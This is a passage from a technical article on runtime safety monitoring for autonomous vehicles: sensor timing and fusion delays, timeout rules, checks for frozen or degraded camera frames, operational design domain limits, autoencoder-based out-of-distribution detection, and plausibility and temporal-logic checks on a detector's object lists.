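A queue that holds only one message solves most of the problem, because the planner then always reads the newest result, at most 50 ms after it arrived. The planner still skips half of the results, but it never had time to process them all. ROS 2's predefined settings for sensor data use a smaller queue than the default and allow some messages to be lost, because recent readings are usually more useful than a complete set.

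Apollo, Baidu's driving software, has the same mismatch. Its cameras produce 20 to 30 frames a second and its lidar 10 scans, while planning takes around 100 ms on average. If the fusion program, which combines the sensors' results, ran every time new data came in, the planner would fall behind and always work on stale data. Liu and colleagues report that Apollo therefore runs fusion at the lidar's 10 Hz. This makes Apollo slower to react to objects that only the cameras detect.

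### Timestamp gaps between fused sensors

A fusion program also has to combine measurements that different sensors took at different times. Sobhani and Kim use the term "time disparity" for the gap between the oldest and newest sensor data behind one output. If the example car's camera frame and lidar scan are taken 80 ms apart, the car moves 1.2 m along the road between them. If it is also turning at 20 degrees a second, its heading changes by 1.6 degrees, which moves an object 30 m away about 0.8 m sideways in the sensor's view. The fusion program may then match a pedestrian in the image with lidar points beside the pedestrian. Software can correct for the car's own motion if both timestamps are accurate, but it has to estimate how far other road users have moved.

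Sobhani and Kim find three kinds of fusion program in Autoware that behave differently when a sensor stops. The first waits until every input has arrived. If the lidar fails, the program's output stops too, so an arrival timeout in the planner catches the fault, but the planner also loses the camera's information. The second runs whenever any input arrives. After the lidar fails, the camera still triggers the program 20 times a second, so the fused output continues on schedule with increasingly old lidar data. The third runs on a timer and can also continue with old data.

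For the last two kinds, the planner needs the timestamp of every sensor used in the fused result. If the fusion program attaches only the newest timestamp, the data-age check passes as long as the camera works.

### Six requirements for one chain

Tools exist for each of these problems, but engineers have to solve all of them in the same car. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a survey from July 2026, list six timing requirements that a deployed driving system must meet at once:

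- The total delay from sensor to actuator has a limit.
- Each piece of work finishes by its own deadline.
- Data stay fresh, and the timestamps of fused data stay close together.
- Engineers state how likely a given delay is, because a fixed worst case is too pessimistic and an average is unsafe.
- An emergency manoeuvre is guaranteed to run even while the normal functions are failing.
- The system detects a likely deadline miss while the work is still in progress.

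Computing times on modern processors vary with the scene and with what other programs are running, so engineers cannot rule out an occasional late result, and a car needs a response that still works when one occurs. The Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe keeps copies of parts of the localisation, planning and control software for this purpose, both on the main computer and on a second one. These copies can bring the car to an emergency stop using dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own motion.

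The sixth requirement lets a monitor warn of a late plan before the deadline. Suppose the plan must be ready 200 ms after the camera takes a frame. The tracker needs 20 ms and the planner 60 ms, so if the detector has not finished by 120 ms, the plan will be late even if the tracker and planner start without delay. A monitor that checks the detector at 120 ms can raise the alarm 80 ms before the deadline, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.2 m in that time.

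A monitor could raise the alarm even earlier, when the detector will probably miss its deadline. Perhaps most runs that are this far behind after 90 ms miss the deadline, but some recover. An earlier alarm leaves more time for a safe response but can trigger emergency manoeuvres that the car did not need. Yano and Azumi cite methods that compare progress with thresholds of this kind, including probabilistic ones. They consider it an open problem to build a detector that covers a whole chain, uses little computing power and connects to the fallback in a production car. They also know of no single analysis that covers all six requirements.

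### Driving with a delay added on purpose

The delay a car can tolerate depends on its software and on the road. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, measured this for one kind of driving network in the CARLA simulator. The network takes images from one camera and the car's speed, and directly outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. They tested four versions, which differed in image size and in how they had adapted the network to that size. Each version drove four routes in two simulated towns, with no traffic, light traffic and heavier traffic, making 12 runs per setting. To add a delay, the simulator kept applying the previous command for a fixed time before switching to the new one.

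With delays of up to 100 ms, the networks completed about 92 to 100 percent of routes and collided in 0 to 25 percent of runs. At 200 ms, they completed 0 to 8 percent of routes and collided in 83 to 100 percent of runs. The samples were small: 92 percent means 11 of 12 runs, and 8 percent means one.

Driving got worse at intermediate delays before route completion fell, so an engineer who checked only completed routes could have accepted too long a delay. With full-size images, one version completed 11 of 12 routes at delays of both 100 ms and 150 ms, but the number of runs with a collision rose from one to seven, and the average number of lane crossings per route rose from about 10 to about 67.

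For delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the network issued only five commands a second. The results therefore do not separate the effect of old data from the effect of infrequent commands. The sharp drop near 150 ms is also specific to this design, in which every steering correction depends on the latest camera result. A controller that follows a planned trajectory can correct its steering from fresh position data while it waits for perception, so it might tolerate longer delays.

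Making a network faster can also make it less accurate. Reducing images to three quarters of their original width and height shortens computing time but makes small objects such as traffic lights harder to recognise. The network ran 42 red lights over its 12 runs with the smaller images and a 50 ms delay, compared with 14 with full-size images and a 100 ms delay, even though the faster version would have scored better on every timing check.

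Liu and colleagues looked for the limit in particular situations. They delayed a simulated car's commands by larger and larger amounts until it crashed:

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Longest safe latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20 km/h | 10 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Cut-in from behind an obstruction | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

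Before the researchers improved it, the driving software they studied took 74 ms on average and 203 ms at worst. The average is well within all four limits, but the worst case exceeds the tightest one. Their changes reduced the worst case to 124 ms.

### Choosing the timeout

An arrival timeout set just above the longest interval seen in testing can still cause frequent alarms, even if frames rarely exceed it. At 20 frames a second, the example car processes 72,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 exceeds the limit, the timeout trips about seven times an hour. Braking at 6 m/s² each time would endanger the traffic behind the car. Unneeded braking is itself a safety defect, and Tesla recalled cars in 2021 because a communication error could cause it.

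The car could instead tolerate one late frame and respond to the second in a row. If late frames occurred independently, two in a row would happen once in 100 million frames, or about once in 1,400 hours. But late frames probably cluster in heavy traffic, because Liu and colleagues found that computing time rises with traffic density. The table compares three rules for a timeout of 100 ms, and its last column shows how long each rule takes to flag a detector that has stopped completely.

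| The car responds to | False alarms if late frames are independent | False alarms if 1 late frame in 10 leads to another | Time to detect a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first late frame | One every 8 minutes | One every 9 minutes | 0.10 s |
| The second in a row | One every 1,400 hours | One every 1.4 hours | 0.15 s |
| The third in a row | One every 14 million hours | One every 14 hours | 0.20 s |

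The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but using it changes the second row by a factor of a thousand. A team that multiplies probabilities without measuring how late frames cluster can badly underestimate its false alarms. Measuring the clustering takes many hours of driving, because one hour contains only about seven late frames.

All three rules fit within the example car's 0.30 s limit on a dry road, so waiting for the third late frame looks like a good choice there. On the slippery road, the car had only an eighth of a second to spare, so only the first rule is fast enough. The team could use that rule and accept an alarm every few minutes, but it is better to make the car drive more slowly when the road is slippery.

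An alarm that requires consecutive lost frames never sounds if a loose connector drops every second frame, even though the planner receives only half of its data. AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection instead counts over a sliding window. For example, a team might require at least five valid messages in the last seven checks. If messages stop completely, the alarm then sounds at the third empty check. With the loose connector, it sounds within about 0.25 s. The protection also sets a condition for accepting the data again, so that the connection doesn't switch rapidly between valid and invalid. AUTOSAR suggests choosing these numbers so that the system can detect a fault and react to it within the fault-tolerant time interval.

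In AUTOSAR's watchdog supervision, developers can let alive supervision fail for a set number of periods before it counts as a fault, but a single missed execution deadline or a wrong order of checkpoints counts immediately. They can still postpone the resulting restart for a short time, for instance to save a record of the error.

Field data suggest that late results tend to come at dangerous moments. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports data from more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of test driving by the self-driving company Pony.ai. Perception took up 74 percent of the computing system's response time. The longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and in near-accidents. Several times the car had to brake hard because its lidar perception was late, including once when an SUV was crossing an intersection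 that the car was about to enter.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a timeout, like an average or maximum latency, is a poor measure of safety by itself, because the same delay can be harmless or dangerous depending on the car's speed, its braking distance and the traffic. They propose a safety score that combines response time with these factors. A simpler approach is to set a fixed timeout for the most demanding situation in the operational design domain (ODD), or to shorten the timeout as the car goes faster.

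### A frozen image with a fresh timestamp

A camera fault can pass every check described so far. Suppose the sensor stops writing new images to memory and the camera driver keeps sending the last one. Each time, the driver attaches the current time and the next sequence number, so both look correct. It also computes the checksum over the old image, and the checksum matches because the bits do not change in transit. Messages arrive every 50 ms, so the timeout never trips. The detector processes the image in its usual 45 ms, reaches all its checkpoints in order and sends its heartbeat, so the watchdog does not restart anything.

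The object list still describes the road as it was when the image froze. After 2 s the car has travelled 30 m, far enough to reach the pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van and who may never have appeared in the list.

Taking the timestamp from the sensor at exposure, instead of from the driver program at sending, helps detect some of these faults. If the sensor stops, its timestamps stop too, and the data-age check fails 0.20 s later. But a sensor can also repeat an old image while its clock keeps running, and a monitor has to compare the images to detect that.

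## Checking sensor data before the model uses them

The monitor can detect a frozen image by comparing frames. Camera sensors add slightly different random noise to every exposure, so two frames almost never match exactly, even when the car is parked. The monitor computes a checksum of each frame's pixels and raises an alarm after, say, three exact repeats. At 20 frames a second, this takes 0.15 s, half of the example car's 0.30 s limit.

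The comparison misses a repeated image if something alters it before it reaches the monitor. For example, a camera driver that prints the time in a corner of each frame makes every repeat look new. A driver that cycles through a buffer of four old frames also goes undetected unless the monitor compares each frame with at least the last four. A completely black or overexposed image can cause a false alarm, because it can repeat exactly while the camera is working.

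### Damaged and blocked frames

The frozen-frame test is one of several integrity checks, which test whether sensor data are intact regardless of what they show:

| Check | Test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The receiver's checksum matches the sender's | Damage that occurs before the sender computes the checksum |
| Dimensions | Width, height and number of bytes match the camera's settings | A frame of the right size with shifted rows |
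| Value range | Each lidar distance lies within the sensor's reach | A wrong distance within that reach |
| Black or white frame | Average brightness is not close to either extreme | A lens that is only half covered |
| Blocked lens | No part of the image stays the same while the car moves | Haze that dims the whole image but lets movement through |

Most of these checks need no more than two passes over the pixels. A frame of 1,280 by 960 has about 1.2 million pixels, so at 20 frames a second each pass covers about 25 million pixels a second, a small load for a modern processor. The blocked-lens check may take several seconds, because the scene has to move before stationary dirt stands out. That is fast enough for dirt that builds up over an hour but too slow for a splash of mud. The check also has to ignore parts of the image that normally stay the same, such as the car's bonnet.

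In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) list 26 failures across the five main components of a car's camera. A few, such as a dead image processor, stop the images completely, so an arrival timeout catches them. Most leave the camera running but change the picture, for example through ice, scratches, condensation, dead pixels or wrong colours. They found a known remedy for nearly every failure, but no approach that handles the whole set. A fault that is easy to detect can still be hard to repair, since a program that easily recognises an entirely black frame can hardly recover what the camera should have recorded.

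They then simulated 130 variants of these failures and ran six object detectors on the altered images. This measured how much each failure harms a detector, but not how often a check would catch it. Detection rates are harder to establish because real examples are scarce. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) report in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that public datasets of difficult driving conditions consist mainly of bad weather, with few hardware or software faults. They released 94 programs that add such faults to recorded data, 41 of them for cameras. The programs label every affected frame with the fault's type and severity, so a developer can count how many faults a check catches, although the faults are simulated.

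### A camera that has tilted

Software needs to know where a camera sits and which way it points. Suppose the example car's camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, and the software calculates a pedestrian's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear. At 30 m that angle is 2.9 degrees. If the camera's bracket slips by half a degree, the software calculates 36 m or 26 m, depending on the direction of the slip. At 15 m/s, a 6 m overestimate makes the software overestimate the time available to brake by 0.4 s, which is more than the time allowed for noticing a fault.

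All the checks in the table pass, because the picture is sharp, complete and new. Finding the error usually requires a second sensor. The monitor uses the stored calibration to project lidar points into the image. A parked car's lidar outline should then line up with its outline in the picture, but at 20 pixels per degree, the bracket's half-degree slip puts them 10 pixels apart. A single mismatch could come from a moving object or a timing gap between the sensors, so the monitor averages the offset over many frames and raises an alarm if it persists.

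Vibration and heat can cause this kind of drift, and Possenti and colleagues cite several methods for detecting it while the vehicle is driving. The comparison shows that two sensors disagree but not which one moved. If both are on the same bracket and tilt together, they still agree. Possenti and colleagues also point out that fusion software designed to tolerate a degraded sensor can hide the fault.

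### Rules about place, speed and weather

A sensor in perfect order can still deliver images from conditions the network was not designed for. Some of those conditions are easy to measure with other sensors, so a monitor can check them without looking at the image. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built such a monitor at the German Aerospace Center. Their drone stood in for an air taxi, which must not land if its downward-facing camera shows people on the landing pad. They set these limits for the network that detects people:

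- Height above ground must be 20 to 50 m, because people look smaller from higher up.
- Speed must be at most 10 m/s, because faster flight can blur the image.
- The camera must point within 10 degrees of straight down, because a tilt changes a person's outline.
- The drone must stay inside fixed boundaries on the airfield, where the background is uniform.

Each rule takes only a comparison or two, so it needs negligible computation, but its result depends on the accuracy of the measurement. The monitor calculates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a stored map from the satellite-based altitude. If the map is 10 m too high at some spot, a drone at 55 m appears to be at 45 m and wrongly passes the check.

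The team flew twelve times over an airfield with mannequins in place of people, deliberately breaking some of the limits, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all 587 images, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. Within the operational design domain (ODD), the figures were 87 and 96 percent. The size of this improvement depends on how far the team chose to exceed the limits, for instance by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The 13 percent of mannequins that the network missed inside the ODD matter more, because those images passed all the rules.

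Fixed limits can also be too simple. EASA's definition of an ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 5 cm during a 5 ms daylight exposure. At dusk the exposure might be 20 ms, and the drone would have to slow to 2.5 m/s to keep the blur the same.

A similar rule could help a car that turns into a low sun. The car can calculate the sun's direction from the date, the time and its position, and compare it with the direction the camera will face after the turn. If the two are close, the car could slow down before the glare begins. On a cloudy day it would slow down unnecessarily, unless it also had a light sensor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* replaces handwritten rules with a learned monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about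 to leave its ODD.

### Four measurements of each image

Torens and colleagues also check the picture itself. Their program calculates four numbers between 0 and 1 for each image:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
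- Edge amount is the share of pixels that reach at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The program makes the same measurements on every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property. This distribution covers quantities between 0 and 1, and two parameters set its shape. An engineer then chooses a quantile as the cut-off. For example, if the fit for edge amount has parameters 2 and 8, the average is 0.2 and 1 percent of the distribution lies below 0.017. A 1 percent test would then reject any image with an edge amount below 0.017.

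A foggy frame from the example car might give these results, with invented limits for the other three properties:

| Property | Calculation | Value | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 158 / 255 | 0.62 | 0.15 to 0.80 | Pass |
| Saturation | 26 / 255 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.70 | Pass |
| Entropy | 5 bits / 8 bits | 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.97 | Pass |
| Edge amount | 12,288 / 1,228,800 pixels | 0.01 | At least 0.017 | Reject |

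According to the fitted curve, about one training image in 300 has so few edges. If failing one test is enough to reject a frame, the monitor rejects this one.

Four tests produce more false alarms than one. If each rejects 1 percent of normal images and the four are independent, the share that fails at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. At 20 frames a second, that is about 2,800 rejected frames an hour. The real figure is probably lower, because properties such as entropy and edge amount tend to rise and fall together. It lies between 1 percent, if the same images fail all four tests, and 4 percent, if no image fails more than one. Like late frames, these false alarms come in runs. A car's images could fail the brightness test for the whole length of an unusually dark tunnel, so waiting for three bad frames in a row would remove few false alarms.

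Testing each image property separately also misses unusual combinations of normal values. Torens and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the training average while accounting for correlations between properties. For example, if two properties have a correlation of 0.8, an image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average in one and two below in the other has a distance of 6.3, although each value is equally unusual on its own.

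The team imitated a sensor fault on the last flight by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy would not have revealed the tape, because they stayed close to their usual values. Edge amount stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so any cut-off between those values separates the two sets of images perfectly. The result is clear, but it covers only one severe blur at one airfield. A thinner film of dirt could easily produce an edge amount between the two values, and a different landscape could have fewer edges to begin with.

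NVIDIA's commercial *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* uses the same approach. It records the normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour of each camera's picture, then reports the camera as invalid if the picture departs from that reference for long enough. Engineers have to repeat the recording when a camera's mounting or scene changes, so the method suits stationary cameras better than those on moving cars. At start-up, SAIM treats every camera as invalid until it has delivered a sustained run of healthy frames, so a camera that is already blocked isn't trusted by default. NVIDIA's documentation gives no detection rates. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) describes an image-quality model for farm machinery, meant to prevent missed obstacles in bad weather.

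Torens and colleagues' four numbers all describe the image as a whole. They do not change if someone mounts the camera upside down, although a detector trained on upright people may well fail. A pedestrian 30 m away might cover 1,000 of the image's 1.2 million pixels, less than a thousandth, so an unfamiliar coat or posture barely changes the four numbers.

### An autoencoder that adds up its evidence

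Engineers can also use a second neural network that learns what normal images look like. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Because it is trained only on the training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. In a variational autoencoder, the compressed form is a probability distribution, so the program can draw several samples from it and rebuild the image from each one.

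Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this into an alarm for a simulated emergency brake. A camera network estimated the distance to a stopped car, and a learned controller used the estimate to brake. They trained the autoencoder on the distance network's own 8,160 training images and set aside another 2,040 for calibration. For each new frame, the monitor does the following:

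1. It rebuilds the frame, for example ten times. The score of each copy is its squared difference from the original, summed over the pixels.
2. It turns each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. If 20 of the 2,040 are as high, p is about 0.01.
3. It combines the ten p-values into one number, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε p^(ε−1) dε, where the product runs over the ten values. M is large only when many of them are small.
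4. It updates a running total: new S = max(0, old S + log M − δ). The constant δ keeps the total near zero on familiar images.
5. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero.

The p-values come from conformal prediction. If new frames come from the same conditions as the calibration images, this method guarantees that flagging every frame with a p-value below 0.01 will flag about 1 percent of them. At 20 frames a second, that is still a false alarm about every five seconds, so the monitor adds up evidence over time.

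One tested setting was δ = 10 and τ = 106. If all ten p-values are 0.5, log M is about −1.6 and the total stays at zero. If all ten are 0.01, log M is about 19, so each frame adds 9 and the total passes 106 after 12 frames, or 0.6 s. But if all ten are 0.05, log M is 7.7, which is less than δ, so the total never rises. A camera could therefore deliver images that are consistently among the strangest 5 percent without ever setting off the alarm. The total also resets after each alarm, so if the p-values stay at 0.01, the next alarm comes 12 frames later, and the car must not treat the time between alarms as a recovery.

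Cai and Koutsoukos trained everything on light rain, from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100, and then ran 200 braking episodes. The rain stayed within that range in 108 of them and exceeded it in 92. In one of the wetter episodes, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 m and the car crashed. The results for several settings were:

| Copies per frame | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Misses in 92 | Average delay |
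|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.9 frames |
| 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 frames |
| 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 frames |
| 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 frames |

The delays are close to a second, about three times the example car's limit of 0.30 s. Part of the delay arose because the test increased the rain gradually, and it had risen by only 2 to 10 points when the alarm sounded. A sudden change might trigger the alarm sooner. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the test included little familiar driving. If each of the 108 familiar episodes lasted about 7 s, like the one the researchers describe in detail, they add up to about 13 minutes. Even then, the total rose noticeably when the car passed a speed-limit sign, which the autoencoder could not rebuild accurately.

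The monitor's computing time grows with the number of copies. The distance network took about 4 ms per frame, while the monitor took 19 ms for five copies, 37 ms for ten and 75 ms for twenty. With frames arriving every 50 ms, the version with twenty copies would fall steadily behind on that computer. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a faster network, which maps familiar images close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. It needs one calculation per frame and combines the p-values of the last few frames instead of those of several copies. This version took 2.2 ms. At its best setting, it had no false alarms or misses and an average delay of 13.3 frames. However, the conformal guarantee no longer strictly holds, because consecutive frames are not independent.

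Autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly even in familiar images, so leaves or lettering that do not affect the network's answer can produce a high score. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes weighting each pixel's error by its influence on that answer. The same slides report a harder test than rain, using airport photographs from Boeing. The monitor had learned from images of aircraft and ground vehicles, and people were the unknown class. A combination of both kinds of network scored about 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

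### Whether an unfamiliar input means a wrong output

Cai and Koutsoukos ran another experiment in which black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers directly from camera images. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input does not necessarily lead to a large error. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) consider OOD detection of limited use for this reason and propose monitoring whether the system is about to break a safety requirement.

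Models also make errors on familiar inputs. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was right about 91 percent of the time. The test photographs are assumed to come from the same distribution as the training ones, so an ideal OOD monitor would have accepted them all, including the 9 percent that the classifier got wrong. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) give 99.9 percent as an example of the accuracy a developer might expect inside the ODD, and note that published models usually have difficulty reaching such targets.

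The argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway is that tests establish an error rate only for the conditions they cover. The network may work well outside those conditions, but nobody has evidence that it does, and a safety argument needs evidence. EASA takes this position in its guidance, which calls for a monitor that checks whether inputs stay within the limits where performance "is guaranteed". By this reasoning, the 36 alarms without a crash were justified, because nobody could have known beforehand that the car would not crash.

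This is a good reason to have an OOD check, but the check can't replace error detection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 frames are unfamiliar and the detector gets 20 of them wrong, along with 45 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect OOD monitor would stop 20 of the 65 errors, reject 80 correct results and let 45 errors through. Whether the monitor is worth having depends largely on the consequences of rejecting a frame. The air taxi can often hover, look again or use another landing pad, so a needless rejection delays it by a few minutes. A car that brakes on a motorway for the 80 frames the detector got right endangers the traffic behind it. The monitor protects neither vehicle from the 45 errors on familiar frames. Those are the main target of a failure predictor, which estimates whether this particular model is wrong on this particular input.

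## Checking what the perception model reports

The example car can lose its pedestrian in three ways, and each leaves different traces for an output check to find:

- In the glare, a pedestrian whom the car has been tracking drops out of the list.
- The pedestrian stays in the list, but the detector labels them as a statue with high confidence.
- The pedestrian steps out from behind the van and never enters the list.

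Monitors look for these traces in four places: the laws of motion, the recent past, a second sensor and the network's own internal values.

### Sizes and speeds that cannot be right

Every entry in the object list implies a physical size. With a camera that has 20 pixels per degree, a person 1.7 m tall and 30 m away covers about 65 pixels. If a box is 65 pixels high but its lower edge puts the person's feet 60 m away, the person would have to be 3.4 m tall, so the monitor rejects the entry. Each size limit applies only to the kind of object it was set for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested monitors on a network that finds runways for landing aircraft, and they note that checks on the position and shape of boxes tend to be specific to one application and need expert knowledge (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026).

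Checking motion takes at least two frames. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, estimate each object's acceleration from the change in its reported speed, and predict its new position from its old one. After allowing for measurement error, their monitor raises an alarm if an object does any of the following:

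- accelerates or brakes harder than 7 m/s²;
- turns faster than 90 degrees in 0.2 s;
- appears too far from its predicted position.

If the pedestrian's reported speed jumps from 1.4 to 4.4 m/s in 0.1 s, the implied acceleration is 30 m/s², far over the limit of 7 m/s². If each speed measurement can be off by 1 m/s, the smallest jump the acceleration test can detect is 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1, or about 2.1 m/s. In simulation, the monitor reliably found sudden speed errors above 2 m/s, which fits the calculation.

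A constant error is much harder to find. The list might give the pedestrian's speed as zero in every frame while they walk towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s. The implied acceleration is zero, and after 0.1 s the pedestrian is only 14 cm from the predicted position, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. The monitor reliably found constant errors in speed only when they exceeded 6 m/s, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 m/s dangerous. Comparing positions a full second apart would reveal a gap of 1.4 m, but the example car has only 0.30 s to notice a fault.

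Plausibility rules can catch the pedestrian labelled as a statue, because a statue should not move. After 0.3 s the pedestrian has moved 42 cm, so the monitor can reject the label without knowing what the object is. The rules cannot help when a pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects, because there is no size or speed to check.

### Objects that vanish, flicker or change class

A monitor that stores earlier lists can detect a missing entry. The tracker predicts where the pedestrian should be in the next frame. If the detector reports nothing near that spot, and the spot is still in the camera's view, the detector has probably missed the person. Yang and Wang's monitor caught the pedestrian in the glare this way. Comparing lists can also reveal that a label has changed from "pedestrian" to "statue", if the detector's first label was correct. But people sometimes walk behind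 vans, so the rule needs an exception for places the camera can't see, and a real miss can go undetected there.

Detectors also lose an object for a frame or two and then find it again, so a rule that tolerates no gaps would cause constant alarms. Yang and Wang therefore require that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead has a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames while it stays there. Using their template, the rule in signal temporal logic is:

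G((ped ∧ dist < 30) → Prop₀.₉,W(conf > 0.8))

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if, then". Prop is true when the condition in its brackets held in at least 90 percent of the last W frames. W is the frame rate times the window length, so W is 20 for a one-second window at 20 frames a second.

A program can evaluate Prop with a ring buffer, a fixed set of slots in which each new value overwrites the oldest. For the example car, it could work like this:

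1. When the tracker first places a pedestrian within 30 m, the program creates 20 slots, writes a 1 in each and sets a counter to 20.
2. In every frame, it writes a 1 in the next slot if the confidence is above 0.8. It writes a 0 if the confidence is lower or the pedestrian is missing from the list.
3. It adds the new value to the counter and subtracts the value it has just overwritten.
4. If the counter falls below 18, it raises an alarm.

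This takes a small, constant amount of computation per frame, regardless of the window's length. Yang and Wang's monitor needed less than 0.1 percent of the detector's processor time and under 1 MB of memory.

The 0 for a missing pedestrian is necessary because a counter updated only when the list contained a pedestrian would stay at 20 throughout the glare. The program therefore depends on the tracker to keep a record of the pedestrian during the glare.

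The length of the window also matters. In one of Yang and Wang's runs, a mailbox hid up to 40 percent of a pedestrian, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before it recovered. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the window:

| Window | Good frames needed | Alarm when the pedestrian vanishes | Three-frame dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9 of 10 | After 0.10 s | Alarm |
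| 1 s | 18 of 20 | After 0.15 s | Alarm |
| 2 s | 36 of 40 | After 0.25 s | No alarm |
| 5 s | 90 of 100 | After 0.55 s | No alarm |

The five-second window is too long for the example car. The original sentence, read literally, is even looser, because it applies the 90 percent requirement to the whole time the pedestrian is within 30 m. A car moving at 3 m/s takes 10 s to cover that distance, so the detector could miss the pedestrian for a full second without breaking the rule.

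Checking the formula also requires deciding whether "ped" is true. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, point out that getting such true-or-false inputs from images usually takes another learned module, which can itself be wrong. They instead compare the camera image with reference images. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and the rule limits the distance between embeddings.

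In one example, a robot's gripper must stay empty, so each frame's distance to reference images of an empty gripper must be at most 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, which breaks the rule in the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped an object. This method doesn't need a detector's labels, but it depends on another network. It also seems better suited to a robot at a workbench than to a car, because nobody can supply reference images of every pedestrian a car might encounter.

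### Twenty-nine of 31 failures

Yang and Wang tested their monitor, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), in the CARLA simulator with the detector YOLOv4. In 100 ordinary runs with clear visibility, the detector was 99 percent reliable and the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5 percent.

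This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the rule, and the monitor checks nearly the same rule. With the simulator's information, the monitor would catch every failure by definition. It probably missed two because it relies on the detector's labels, while the simulator has each object's true identity. In both cases the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, which fits this explanation. The 93.5 percent therefore mainly measures how often the rule still works when the monitor has only the detector's labels.

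The result does not cover errors outside the rule. If the detector reported a pedestrian 5 m too far away with a confidence of 0.9, the error would count as neither a failure nor a missed alarm. The rule also counts some events that may be harmless, such as the dip behind the mailbox. With a two-second window, that event would no longer count as a failure or a catch.

The samples are small as well. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 79 to 99 percent. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent. If each run lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. Those 100 runs were also in clear weather, and a monitor that checks for steady confidence is more likely to raise false alarms in rain and fog.

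### Agreement with another sensor

A lidar can provide evidence of a pedestrian even if no network recognises one. Buerkle and colleagues divide a 100 by 100 m area around the car into cells 0.5 m wide. Lidar points in a cell raise the probability that it is occupied, except for points from the road surface or from things the car can pass under. Their monitor then compares the cells with the object list. If a cell is probably occupied but no reported object covers it, the detector has missed something. If a reported object covers no occupied cell, it is probably a ghost, an object that does not exist.

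The grid reveals the missed pedestrian in the glare because the lidar points remain after the camera detection has gone. It can also reveal a missed detection of the person stepping out from behind the van, who has no history for a consistency check to use. It does not help with the statue, because the labelled object covers the right cells and the grid contains no classes.

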